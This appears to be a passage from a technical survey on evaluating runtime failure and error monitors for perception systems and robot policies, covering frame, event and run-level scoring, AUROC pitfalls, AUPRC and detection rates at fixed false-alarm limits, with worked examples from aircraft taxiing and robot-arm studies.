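Speed is the clearest example. At 2.5 metres a second instead of 5, the drift described at the start of this section takes 23 seconds to reach the runway limit, so the image taken two seconds after the centre line becomes a negative. Changing the controller's weights or the time limit has similar effects. The time limit was 8 seconds in the conference version by Gupta and colleagues and 10 in the later paper, so the detection rates in the two papers refer to different positives.

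Retraining the network can change which states are unsafe. When Chakraborty and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on images from the tube, the tube shrank by 20%. On a runway left out of the retraining, some unsafe states became safe and some safe ones became unsafe. An evaluator who kept the old labels would count some correct alarms as false and some misses as correct passes.

The time needed to recompute depends on what changed. Rendering images and running TaxiNet took most of the 15 hours, and training the network that represents the tube took only two. After a change of speed or controller weights, the old images and estimates remain valid, so two hours might be enough. A new runway needs new images, and it also needs its own tube because a single model for all five runways did not train stably. Recomputing also takes longer for more complex robots. For an indoor robot with five state variables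 instead of three, Chakraborty and Bansal needed about six and a half days.

Positives can also become very rare. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applies the three metrics to monitors on about 2,300 road images, first counting every missed object as a positive and then only the missed objects that would lead to a collision with a stopped car. The sum of safety gain and residual hazard falls from 0.40–0.47 to about 0.005, which leaves roughly a dozen positives. This sum should be the same for every monitor, so the reported figures are not fully consistent.

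Finally, the label can be wrong if the simulator is inaccurate. The model used to compute the taxiing tube assumes that the aircraft keeps a constant speed and turns exactly as commanded, with no wind or skidding. Recorded footage from a real runway cannot easily replace the simulator. If a pilot takes over when the aircraft drifts, the recording does not show whether the aircraft would have recovered on its own, and an evaluator cannot safely let it continue to find out.

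## Scoring by frame, by run and by time of alarm

The four labels say which moments should raise an alarm, but an evaluator must also decide what counts as one case. A contract violation that lasts three seconds at 10 frames a second can count as 30 positives or as one, or it can make a whole run count as one positive. Evaluators use three units:

- Frame-level scoring counts every image separately.
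- Event-level scoring counts each unbroken stretch of positive frames as one positive, and each unbroken stretch of alarms as one alarm.
- Run-level scoring counts each run once. The run is positive if a positive moment occurs anywhere in it, and an alarm at any time counts as an alarm for the run.

### One monitor, three scores

Suppose a test consists of ten one-minute runs at 10 frames a second, or 6,000 frames. One run contains two violations, one lasting 20 seconds and the other half a second. A second run contains a single half-second violation, and the other eight are clean. The monitor raises an alarm on the last 190 frames of the long violation and misses both short ones. It also raises false alarms on 58 frames, in four bursts, each in a different clean run.

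| Unit | Detection rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 190/210 = 90% | 58/5,790 = 1% | 190/248 = 77% |
| Event | 1/3 = 33% | 4 in under 10 minutes, or about 25 an hour | 1/5 = 20% |
| Run | 1/2 = 50% | 4/8 = 50% | 1/5 = 20% |

The frame-level detection rate is high because the long violation supplies 200 of the 210 positive frames. Event-level scoring has no count of negative events to divide by, so evaluators report false alarms per hour instead of a false-alarm rate. The run-level false-alarm rate depends on run length. Cutting each of the eight clean runs in half would lower it from 50% to about 25% with the same monitor.

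The best unit for scoring a monitor depends on the fallback. Scoring by frame suits the fallback of Gupta and colleagues, which slows the aircraft slightly for each alarm. Scoring by event suits a vehicle that stops when an alarm begins and drives on when it ends, and scoring by run suits a fallback that ends the run.

### From a rate to alarms per hour

At 10 frames a second, a monitor scores 36,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame means about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. One false alarm an hour requires a per-frame rate of 1/36,000, or about 0.003%. The taxiing system runs at 25 cycles a second, where a 1% rate means 900 false alarms an hour.

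These figures are per frame, but neighbouring frames are so alike that a monitor that raises a false alarm on one will probably do so on the next. The table shows how much this matters when a monitor raises false alarms on 1% of frames.

| How the false alarms fall | Separate alarms per hour | One-minute runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, frame by frame | about 360 | 99.8% |
| In bursts of 5 seconds | about 7 | 11% |
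| Over whole one-minute runs | 0.6 | 1% |

The same rate per frame can mean an alarm in nearly every run or in one run out of a hundred. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by reporting the number of alarm bursts and their length.

Correlation between frames affects detection too. If a monitor caught 90% of positive frames and its misses were independent, it would miss all five frames of a half-second violation only once in 100,000 violations. If its scores on those frames rise and fall together, it may miss one such violation in ten.

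If false alarms come in independent bursts, three hours of clean driving without an alarm are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the monitor raises at most one burst an hour on average. Counting the 108,000 frames in those three hours separately adds little evidence, and a test on one sunny morning does not show how often the monitor raises false alarms in rain.

### Highest score so far

When an alarm hands control to a person or stops the vehicle for good, the monitor's scores after the first alarm have no effect. Most recent work on this case concerns robot policies, which are learned networks that turn camera images, and often a written instruction, directly into movements of a robot arm. Detectors for these policies monitor the whole policy, not a perception module. A positive is a run in which the robot failed its task, whether it misjudged where the cup was or saw it correctly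 but gripped it badly. The results therefore don't show how well a monitor finds perception errors, but the scoring rules also apply to perception monitors because they use only scores, times and labels.

*SAFE* (2025) presents a detector that reads a policy's internal activations, and explains the rule most clearly. A successful run becomes a false alarm if the score passes the threshold even once, and it stays a correct pass only if the score never does. The evaluator should therefore replace the score *s*ₜ with the highest score so far,

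*s̄*ₜ = max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ),

and compute AUROC from its value at the end of each run.

Averaging the scores over a run can rank runs differently from taking the highest score. Suppose a successful run scores 0.2 on every frame except one, which scores 0.9, and a failed run scores 0.2 in its first half and 0.6 in its second. The failed run has the higher average, but any threshold low enough to catch it also stops the successful run, and a threshold of 0.7 stops only the successful run. The highest scores, 0.9 and 0.6, correctly rank the runs in the order they would be stopped as the threshold is lowered.

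Setting the threshold from each successful run's highest score controls the run-level false-alarm rate directly, with no conversion from a frame-level rate. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) use 50 successful runs and set the threshold at the second-highest of these scores. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 2/51 (3.9%) chance of exceeding it. Lee and Har first average each score with the four before it so that a single spike doesn't decide the outcome, but this can also delay a correct alarm.

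Sinha and colleagues addressed a related problem for perception. They adapted a conformal method that covers a single prediction so that its guarantee holds when a monitor scores every step of a run. Their calibration bounds misses, whereas Lee and Har's bounds false alarms.

### A clock can pass for a detector

A run's highest score can't fall as the run continues, so longer runs tend to score higher. In the LIBERO simulator, a common test bed for robot arms, a run stops when the robot succeeds and otherwise continues to a time limit, so failed runs are always the longest. *SAFE* points out that a detector that only counted elapsed time would look perfect. Its evaluation avoids this by cutting all runs of a task to the length of the shortest one.

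Frame-level scoring has the same weakness, even when all runs are equally long. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) measured it with a control experiment. The paper tested eight detectors on nine disturbances, such as sensor noise or a stuck engine, while a trained policy landed a simulated spacecraft. Each disturbance began at step 166 of at most 500 and lasted to the end of the run. Every step from 166 on was a positive, and every earlier step was a negative.

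The control used the same labels on undisturbed runs, so the later steps counted as positives although nothing had happened to the spacecraft. A detector that responds only to disturbances should then have an AUROC of about 0.5. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories drift apart, scored 0.812, and five others scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

This happens because scores drift over the run. The spacecraft spends the early steps falling and the later ones near or on the ground, which probably explains much of the drift. Two of the eight detectors had AUROCs below 0.5 in the control (0.457 and 0.376). Their scores tended to fall over the run, so the ordinary test would understate their performance.

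Mittag and colleagues correct for this with matched-time negatives. For each disturbed run, they take an undisturbed run with the same random seed and compare the disturbed run's scores after the onset with the undisturbed run's scores at the same time steps. Suppose, for example, that a useless detector outputs scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 over the four steps of every run, disturbed or not, and that the disturbance begins at step 3.

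- Comparing later steps with earlier ones sets 0.3 and 0.4 against 0.1 and 0.2. Every positive wins, and AUROC is 1.
- Comparing the same steps across the two runs sets 0.3 and 0.4 against 0.3 and 0.4. One pair is a win, one a loss and two are ties, and AUROC is 0.5.

The average AUROC over the nine disturbances fell from 0.901 to 0.539 for the detector that had reached 0.812 in the control. It fell only from 0.935 to 0.874 for the best detector, which predicts the next state and uses the prediction error as its score. Mittag and colleagues report a cruder diagnostic, which subtracts the control result from the raw AUROC and adds 0.5. By a rough calculation, it would give these two detectors 0.59 and 0.76.

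The experiment covers one simple environment, one policy and detectors that read eight numbers instead of images, so the size of the effect on a camera system is unknown. But the mechanism does not depend on those details. A taxiing aircraft also sees different things late in a run than early in it, and the disturbances in Sinha and colleagues' simulations always began well into the run. A detector that tracked only elapsed time would therefore score well on a frame-level test of those runs. It would not score well on their run-level count of false alarms, because it would also stop the fault-free runs.

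Matching by seed needs a simulator that can repeat a run without the disturbance. With recorded footage, an evaluator can only compare positive frames with frames from a similar point in other, clean runs, which is a weaker control.

### Detection time

Run-level detection does not depend on when the alarm came. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), for instance, counts a failed run as detected if the detector raises a warning at any step. It separately reports the detection time, which is the step of the first warning.

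Average detection time depends on how the evaluator treats misses. *SAFE* expresses the time as a fraction of the run and gives an undetected failure a value of 1, while Lee and Har average over detected failures only. Suppose monitor A catches five of ten failures, each 40% of the way through the run, and monitor B catches the same five at the same point and the other five at 80%. Over detected failures, A averages 40% and B 60%, so A looks faster, although B was never slower and caught twice as many. With misses counted as 1, A averages 70% and B 60%.

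Lee and Har leave out results where the detection rate, or the share of successful runs without an alarm, is below 0.4, because a monitor can raise alarms early without being accurate. One of their baselines had the earliest average detection time in the table, 3.57% of the way through the run, but its balanced accuracy (the mean of those two rates) was 0.508, about what guessing would give.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines correctness and speed in one metric, timestep-wise accuracy. If a detector raises an alarm at step 50 of a failed 200-step run, its prediction is correct for only the last three quarters of the run. The metric rewards early alarms, but it measures earliness from the start of the run rather than from the mistake.

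How quickly a detector raises an alarm also depends on its threshold, which does not affect AUROC. In the spacecraft tests, the detector with the best matched-time AUROC took an average of 272 of a possible 334 steps to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score it had given on normal validation data. A detector with a slightly lower AUROC (0.839) took 49 steps. Delay alone can also mislead. Mittag and colleagues measure it from the onset to the next score above the threshold, so a detector that was already raising alarms before the onset would have a delay of zero.

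### What "early" means

*ActProbe* (2026) defines an early alarm as one that comes before a person could recognise the failure by eye. However, its timing metrics use the length of the run rather than annotated failure times, according to *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

Podolinsky and colleagues define the failure onset as the moment when the policy makes an obvious mistake, or when its progress stalls so badly that someone has to intervene. A failed run counts as detected early if the first alarm comes at or before the onset. They plot this early detection rate against the run-level false-alarm rate and take the area under the curve up to a false-alarm rate of 40%, divided by 0.4 so that a perfect detector scores 100%. They consider detectors with higher false-alarm rates impractical.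 On an aircraft, the limit would have to be far lower, since false alarms in 40% of one-minute runs would mean about 31 an hour if they occur independently.

A detector with random scores would get at most about 20% on this measure if failures begin no later than successful runs end. On tasks it had not seen in training, the paper's detector scored 39.0% in the hardest simulated test and 25.8% on a real robot, where the best baseline scored 25.1%. The real-robot result is not far above chance.

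The onset of a failure is often a matter of judgement, although a contract violation in a simulator has an exact onset. Podolinsky and colleagues had a commercial AI model mark the onset from video. *SAFE* used human annotators, who found it hard to say when some failures began, such as when a robot misses the same object repeatedly until time runs out. If the robot behaves plausibly but is too slow, both place the onset at the end of the run, so any alarm on that run is early by definition.

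### Alarms before, during and after a violation

Suppose a violation lasts from second 20 to second 22 of a run, and a monitor raises a single one-frame alarm. The table shows how four rules count it.

| Rule | Alarm at second 19 | Alarm at second 21 | Alarm at second 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame by frame | false alarm | hit | false alarm |
| Any alarm in the run | hit | hit | hit |
| First alarm at or before the onset | hit | miss | miss |
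| Alarms from the onset on | reported separately | hit | hit |

The last rule comes from *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026). This rule measures whether a detector recognises a failure, while the rule above it measures whether the detector can help prevent one. The first-violation label for perception contracts leads to the third rule.

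An alarm before the violation may be a coincidence. A monitor that raised alarms at random, once a minute on average, would have raised one before second 20 in 28% of runs. The usual check is the false-alarm rate on clean runs, which would be 63% for this monitor in one-minute runs. An evaluator can also count only alarms raised within a short window before the onset. With a two-second window, this monitor would get credit for only about 3% of violations.

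The window should match how long the cause takes to build up. When rain thickens over five seconds, as in Sinha and colleagues' simulations, an alarm three seconds before the violation may well be a response to the rain, but frame-level scoring with contract labels would still count it as a false alarm.

Alarms are easier to raise after the onset of a failure, because the failure is already visible. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that 64–66% of the frames in failed simulated runs came after the onset, compared with 9–14% on a real robot, where an operator stopped each failing run after about two seconds. Run-level AUROC was 0.86 to 1.00 in simulation and 0.60 to 0.70 on the robot. The gap remained when the simulated test was cut to the same number of runs as the robot test, so sample size does not explain it. The paper attributes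 the gap to how much of each failure the recordings contain, although simulation and robot also differ in other ways.

For a taxiing aircraft, the evaluator can convert an alarm's delay into distance. In the earlier example of an unnoticed heading error, the aircraft drifts 2.6 metres if the alarm comes three seconds after the onset. That drift may be harmless if the aircraft starts on the centre line, but from 8 metres out it can take the aircraft past the 10-metre failure limit. If the evaluator reports the share of violations caught by each second before and after the onset, instead of a single detection rate, engineers with different fallbacks can apply their own deadlines.

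## Why a higher AUROC can belong to the worse monitor

AUROC is the standard score for comparing monitors. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reviewed the literature on novelty detection and found no paper that left it out. But the monitor with the higher AUROC can be far worse at every false-alarm rate a vehicle could tolerate.

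### Two curves that cross

Suppose an evaluator tests two monitors on the same cases. Monitor A detects 60% of errors at a 1% false-alarm rate. Monitor B detects 5% of errors at a 1% false-alarm rate and 95% at a 20% false-alarm rate. Each monitor's ROC curve connects its points to (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines.

The area under a straight line is its width times its average height, so the two areas are:

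AUROC of A = 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.795

AUROC of B = 0.01 × 0.025 + 0.19 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.975 = 0.875

Monitor B's AUROC is eight points higher. The table shows what each monitor catches and the false alarms it would raise on ordinary images at 25 images a second.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per second | Detection rate, A | Detection rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 | 60% | 5% |
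| 5% | 1.25 | 62% | 24% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 64% | 48% |
| 20% | 5 | 68% | 95% |
| 50% | 12.5 | 80% | 97% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, A catches twelve times as many positives as B. B catches more only at false-alarm rates above 13.7%, where it raises more than three false alarms a second.

AUROC is the detection rate averaged evenly over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. Rates up to 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so A's large lead there adds less than 0.003 to its AUROC. Rates above 20% add 0.109 to B's lead, although no vehicle could operate with so many false alarms.

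Such curves might arise if A clearly detects three fifths of the errors and scores the rest at random, while B gives nearly every error a fairly high score but gives the highest scores to harmless images with glare.

A monitor with a respectable AUROC can also be unusable. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) audits detectors of unusual events in surveillance video. Even when training and test footage came from the same data set, the threshold that caught 90% of the unusual frames gave a median of 26,406 false alarms per hour, out of 36,000 frames. The paper links this many false alarms to AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.9.

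AUROC can also fail to reflect changes at the threshold an operator cares about. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when a car's laser-based object detector has missed a road user ahead. Increasing the number of successive frames the monitor uses from one to four raised AUROC from 0.679 to 0.692, but the false-alarm rate needed to catch 95% of the misses barely changed (82.6% and 82.7%). Going from four frames to eight raised AUROC only to 0.697, but that false-alarm rate fell to 77.4%.

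One remedy is to average the detection rate over only the usable false-alarm rates. The *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (2026), a cosmology contest, scores novelty detectors by their mean detection rate at 100 false-alarm rates spaced logarithmically from 0.1% to 5%. On this measure, A would score about 0.39 and B about 0.06.

### Easy cases

Because AUROC compares random positives with random negatives, it depends on how hard the test cases are to tell apart. Suppose a share *w* of the negatives is so easy that every positive outscores them. Then

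AUROC = *w* + (1 − *w*) × (AUROC on the other negatives).

Suppose a taxiing monitor has an AUROC of 0.70 on images with rain or glare. The evaluator then adds clear morning images until they make up 80% of the negatives, and all of them score below every positive. AUROC rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.94, but the monitor is no better at recognising errors in rain or glare. Adding easy positives, such as images from a blacked-out camera, has the same effect.

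In Mittag and colleagues' spacecraft tests, AUROC depended heavily on how hard the disturbance was to detect. In one series, the disturbance exaggerated every change in the spacecraft's state. Their best detector had an AUROC of 0.608 when the changes were 1.15 times their normal size and 0.927 when they were 2.2 times.

The proportion of easy positives can also reverse a ranking. When several groups of positives share the same negatives, the overall AUROC is the average of the groups' AUROCs, weighted by group size. Suppose monitor C has an AUROC of 1.00 on easy positives and 0.60 on hard ones, and monitor D has 0.95 and 0.75. If half the positives are easy, D has the higher overall AUROC, 0.85 to 0.80. If 90% are easy, C has the higher one, 0.96 to 0.93.

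If 80% of ordinary images in operation are easy, including them in the test is correct, and the resulting AUROC describes the average pair of images. But it does not show which conditions produce the false alarms. If all the false alarms come from the hard 20% of negatives, taken in rain or glare, an overall false-alarm rate of 1% means a rate of 5% in those conditions. Evaluators can show this by reporting results for hard conditions separately.

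### Mixed conditions

Pooling results across conditions can raise the AUROC of a monitor that only recognises the condition. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of clear images and 45% of foggy ones, and the test contains equal numbers of each. A monitor that scores every foggy image 1 and every clear image 0 has an AUROC of 0.5 within each condition, because all the images in a condition get the same score. But 90% of the wrong outputs come from foggy images, compared with 37% of the correct ones, so the monitor's pooled AUROC is 0.77.

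That score is partly informative because fog makes errors more likely, but it would not help determine which estimates to trust when an aircraft must taxi in fog.

Conversely, a monitor can have the higher AUROC in every condition and the lower AUROC on the pooled test. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs such a case. If we restate it for a runway camera, half the outputs in each condition are wrong.

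- Score U is 4 for a correct output in the morning, 8 in the evening and 12 at night. For a wrong output, it is one higher (5, 9 or 13).
- Score V is 0 for every correct output. For a wrong one, it is 1 with probability 17/24 and −1 otherwise, in every condition.

Within each condition, U has an AUROC of 1 and V has 0.71. On an equal mix of all three conditions, U drops to 0.67 because it gives a correct output at night a higher score (12) than a wrong one in the morning (5). V stays at 0.71, which is now the higher AUROC. Testing the conditions two at a time would not reveal the problem, since U's AUROC on any mix of two is at least 0.75.

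Which ranking matters depends on how the vehicle sets its threshold. With one threshold for the whole day, U would have to raise an alarm on every evening and night image to catch the morning's errors. With a separate threshold for each condition, U would be perfect.

Movahhedrad and colleagues start from a known formula for how the mix affects a comparison. Let *q*ᵍ be the share of cases from condition *g*, πᵍ the share of those that are positive, and *p* the overall prevalence. Let *d*ᵍʰ be how much more often U than V ranks a positive from condition *g* above a negative from condition *h*. Then

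AUROC(U) − AUROC(V) = Σ *q*ᵍ *q*ʰ πᵍ (1 − πʰ) *d*ᵍʰ / (*p*(1 − *p*)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of conditions. Winning within every condition makes the terms with *g* = *h* positive, but the others can still be negative. With 15 conditions, there are 15 terms within conditions and 210 between them. The formula lets an evaluator look for the worst mix, or prove that no mix reverses the ranking.

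Movahhedrad and colleagues applied this to ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression. They ran a fixed classifier, ResNet-50, on 1,000 photographs with each kind of damage at three severities, or 45,000 images in total. ResNet-50's error rate ranged from 24.7% under slight brightening to 93.0% under heavy impulse noise. They compared four confidence scores as error monitors, two at a time, which gave six pairs at each severity and 18 comparisons overall. They picked the winner of each comparison on 316 of the photographs and checked it on 342 others.

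| Grouping of the damage | One score won in every group | Confirmed for every mix | Undecided | Reversed under some mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 families (noise, blur, weather, digital) | 15 of 18 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 separate types | 14 of 18 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

In the one reversal, the earlier winner lost by at least 0.05 at the least favourable mix the search found. This is a mild result, but all four scores come from the same final outputs of one network, so they are probably more alike than the monitors an engineer would compare.

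A second experiment compared 35 ways of estimating a language model's uncertainty on four sets of questions. In 239 of the 595 pairs, one method won on all four sets, but in 66 of those pairs the winner lost under some mix of the sets. Replacing each score with its rank among scores from the same question set removed all 66 reversals. But this also discards real differences in risk between conditions, such as the higher error rate in fog. The reversals also depended on what counted as a correct answer. Of 62 that Movahhedrad and colleagues found in one half of the data, only 13 persisted in the other half under all three definitions they tried.

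### The distance between scores

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose one monitor scores negatives between 0 and 0.1 and positives between 0.9 and 1, while another scores negatives between 0.50 and 0.51 and positives between 0.52 and 0.53. Both have an AUROC of 1, but the second separates them perfectly only with a threshold between 0.51 and 0.52. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that an engineer would prefer the first, because its performance does not drop sharply when the threshold is slightly off.

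Their alternative is the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It requires scores between 0 and 1. The evaluator plots the false-alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold, takes the area under each curve, and averages the two areas:

AUTC = (area under the false-alarm curve + area under the miss curve) / 2.

A lower AUTC is better, and a perfect monitor with full separation scores 0. The area under the false-alarm curve equals the average score of the negatives, and the area under the miss curve equals one minus the average score of the positives, so AUTC depends only on the distance between these two averages. It is 0.05 for the first monitor above and 0.49 for the second, while random scores give 0.5.

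Humblot-Renaux and colleagues name three limits of AUTC. It gives better results to scores near 0 and 1 than to scores that match the true probability of a positive. It weights misses and false alarms equally unless the evaluator changes the weights. Rescaling the scores also changes the AUTC.

The last of these is the most serious. An engineer could divide all scores below 0.515 by ten and move the higher ones up to about 0.95. The second monitor's AUTC would fall from 0.49 to 0.05, although it could raise the same alarms as before. A gap is useful only if it is wide compared with how far the scores drift in operation, and AUTC does not measure drift.

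In Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' own results, AUTC also disagrees with performance at a fixed threshold. They compared two novelty monitors for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN uses an adjusted softmax probability, and SNGP uses a network designed to preserve distances between images. The table shows both monitors' results on two sets of novel images, with thresholds that raise false alarms on 5% of the CIFAR-10 images.

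| Novel images | Monitor | AUROC | AUTC | Novel images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ImageNet photographs | ODIN | 0.991 | 0.34 | 4.3% |
| | SNGP | 0.974 | 0.26 | 14.1% |
| House numbers | ODIN | 0.899 | 0.40 | 50.9% |
| | SNGP | 0.991 | 0.18 | 5.0% |

On the ImageNet photographs, AUTC ranks SNGP above ODIN, even though SNGP misses three times as many novel images. AUROC ranks the two correctly on both sets.

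The table better supports another of their arguments. Most benchmarks treat each set of novel images as a separate problem, so the threshold can differ between sets, but a vehicle has to use one threshold for everything it meets. With the threshold fixed in advance, ODIN misses half of the house numbers despite its AUROC of 0.899 on them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold without the test images, keeping it for all test sets, and reporting both error rates at that threshold alongside any area under the curve.

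### The area under the precision–recall curve

Many papers recommend the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) when positives are rare. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a study of novelty detection in network data, describes AUROC as overly optimistic in that case and AUPRC as better suited.

For the crossing curves, AUPRC does pick the better monitor. If 1% of the cases are positives, it is about 0.24 for A and 0.045 for B. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, explain where the difference comes from. Take each positive's score in turn as the threshold *t*. Let *F*(*t*) be the false-alarm rate at that threshold and *R*(*t*) the share of all cases that raise an alarm. Then

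AUROC = 1 − average of *F*(*t*)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *p*) × average of *F*(*t*)/*R*(*t*).

Dividing by *R*(*t*) gives more weight to false alarms at high thresholds, where the monitor raises few alarms. For example, the eight scores from the first section belong, in descending order, to a positive, a negative, a positive, a negative, a positive and three negatives. Swapping either the second and third or the fourth and fifth corrects one misordered pair and raises AUROC from 0.80 to 0.87. AUPRC, computed as the average precision at the three positives, rises from 0.76 to 0.87 with the first swap but only to 0.81 with the second.

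McDermott and colleagues conclude that rare positives alone are not a reason to prefer AUPRC. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed otherwise, 167 of them without citing a source. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are much worse than misses, and AUROC when misses are worse, because the operator will then choose a low threshold.

A vehicle doesn't fit this division well. Misses are serious, but the operator can't choose a low threshold if false alarms then stop the vehicle every few seconds. The threshold has to be higher, so the order of the highest scores matters most, which favours AUPRC.

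Like precision, however, AUPRC depends on the prevalence in the test set, which the evaluator often chooses. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, A scores 0.85 and B 0.82, so AUPRC barely reflects their difference at low false-alarm rates. It also still averages over thresholds. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tests detectors for industrial plants at a fixed false-alarm rate of 0.1% and objects that AUPRC includes thresholds an operator would never select.

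### When AUROC is a good guide

AUROC is suitable for comparing monitors when nobody knows what alarm threshold will be used. A laboratory that publishes a monitor cannot know whether users will respond to each alarm by slowing a vehicle slightly or by stopping it on the runway. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for this case because it gives equal credit for correcting any ranking mistake.

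It also helps that AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, but this holds only while the positives and the negatives each stay the same in kind. If prevalence changes because the mix of conditions changes, as when a wet season brings more fog, AUROC can change too. AUROC also doesn't depend on which class the evaluator calls positive, provided the scores are reversed along with the labels. AUPRC does depend on that choice, so *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, computes AUPRC both ways and combines the two values, while keeping AUROC as its main metric.

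AUROC is also steadier than a single point on the curve, because it uses every pair of a positive and a negative. The detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate depends on a threshold set by the few highest-scoring negatives. Yatbaz and colleagues trained each version of their monitor three times from different random starts. For their best version, the standard deviation was 0.003 for AUROC, 0.013 for the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, and 0.104 for the detection rate at a fixed score threshold of 0.5. The last figure is larger partly because retraining shifts the scores, which moves the operating point along the curve. These standard deviations reflect variation between training runs and don't include uncertainty from a limited test set.

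If one monitor's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, the monitor with the higher AUROC is also better at every operating point. In theory, one score always gives the highest detection rate at every false-alarm rate. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes that when the positives are novel inputs, this score is the likelihood ratio, which is the input's probability under the novel distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution. Real monitors can only approximate it, because nobody knows the two distributions.

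In practice, the monitor with the highest AUROC sometimes also has the lowest false-alarm rate at high detection rates. The version of Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor with the highest AUROC had the lowest false-alarm rate at every detection rate they tried from 70% to 97%. In the spacecraft tests, the detector with the best AUROC also had the lowest false-alarm rate at 95% detection for eight of the nine disturbances. On the ninth, the detector with the best AUROC (0.636) had a false-alarm rate of 88% at 95% detection, while one with an AUROC of 0.489, slightly worse than random scores, had a rate of 76%.

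Evaluators can check for crossings by plotting both curves with the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, rates below 1% occupy a thin strip at the left edge, where the difference between A and B is easy to overlook.

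## Detection rate at a fixed low false-alarm rate

An evaluator who knows how many false alarms a vehicle can tolerate can compare monitors at that false-alarm rate alone. The metric is the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, often written TPR@α, where α is the limit. Measuring it takes three steps:

1. Set aside negatives that played no part in training the perception module or the monitor, and score them.
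2. Place the threshold so that a share α of these scores lies above it. With 10,000 negatives and a 1% limit, it goes just below the hundredth-highest score.
3. Keep this threshold and score the positives. The share above it is the detection rate.

The false-alarm rate on the negatives from step 1 is 1% by construction, so a careful evaluator also measures it on a second set.

If an alarm ends the run, the procedure uses the highest score of each run. *TMT* (2026), a monitor that looks for behaviour an attacker has planted in a robot policy, finds the value that 99% of the highest scores from normal runs stay below. For one of its two scores, it then adds a safety margin equal to the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread, of those highest scores.

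Other fields already measure detection at a fixed low false-alarm rate. Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023) report in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* that anti-virus makers tune their products on this metric and tolerate a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 or less. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) recommends false-alarm limits of 0.1% or 0.001% for attacks that guess whether a record was in a model's training data. One such attack detected nothing at 0.1%. *TERMon* (2026), a study of monitors built into hardware, tested a design that raised alarms on 0.27% of novel house-number images and 0.71% of ordinary images, which is worse than random.

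### Deriving the limit from the fallback

The right limit depends on the consequences of an unnecessary fallback. Suppose that a taxi run lasts five minutes, an unnecessary stop causes a two-minute delay, and the operator accepts losing 1% of taxiing time to false alarms. That allows an average delay of three seconds per run, or one unnecessary stop in 40 runs, so the limit is a run-level false-alarm rate of 2.5%.

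It is safer to state the false-alarm limit per run than per image, because the equivalent limit per image depends on how long each false alarm lasts. At 25 images a second, a limit of one false alarm per 300,000 images would allow false alarms on one image in 300,000 if each lasted one image, but on about 0.04% of images if each lasted five seconds.

This budget ignores the cost of misses. If the evaluator can put a cost *L* on a miss and a cost *c* on a false alarm, the average cost per case is

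*p*(1 − *D*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*Fc*,

with prevalence *p*, detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *F*. Lowering the threshold raises both *D* and *F*. It pays as long as each extra percentage point of false alarms brings more than (1 − *p*)*c*/(*pL*) extra points of detection, which is a condition on the slope of the ROC curve.

With one positive per 1,000 cases and a miss 100 times as costly as a false alarm, the required slope is about 10. For the previous section's two monitors with crossing curves, this means running A at a 1% false-alarm rate and not running B at all. If a miss were 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm, B at a 20% false-alarm rate would have the lower expected cost, although a vehicle could hardly move with five false alarms a second. When an unnecessary emergency stop can itself cause a collision, *c* and *L* can be probabilities of harm instead of amounts of money.

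### Precision when violations are rare

Suppose one frame in 1,000 is a contract violation, and a monitor catches 60% of violations at a 1% false-alarm rate. A million frames contain 1,000 violations and 999,000 negatives. The monitor raises 600 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so its precision is 600/10,590, or about 5.7%.

Better detection would hardly improve precision, since a monitor that caught every violation at the same false-alarm rate would reach only 9.1%. Reducing false alarms helps far more, as the table shows for a constant detection rate of 60%.

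| Violations | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame in 100 | 38% | 86% | 98% |
| 1 frame in 1,000 | 5.7% | 38% | 86% |
| 1 frame in 10,000 | 0.6% | 5.7% | 38% |

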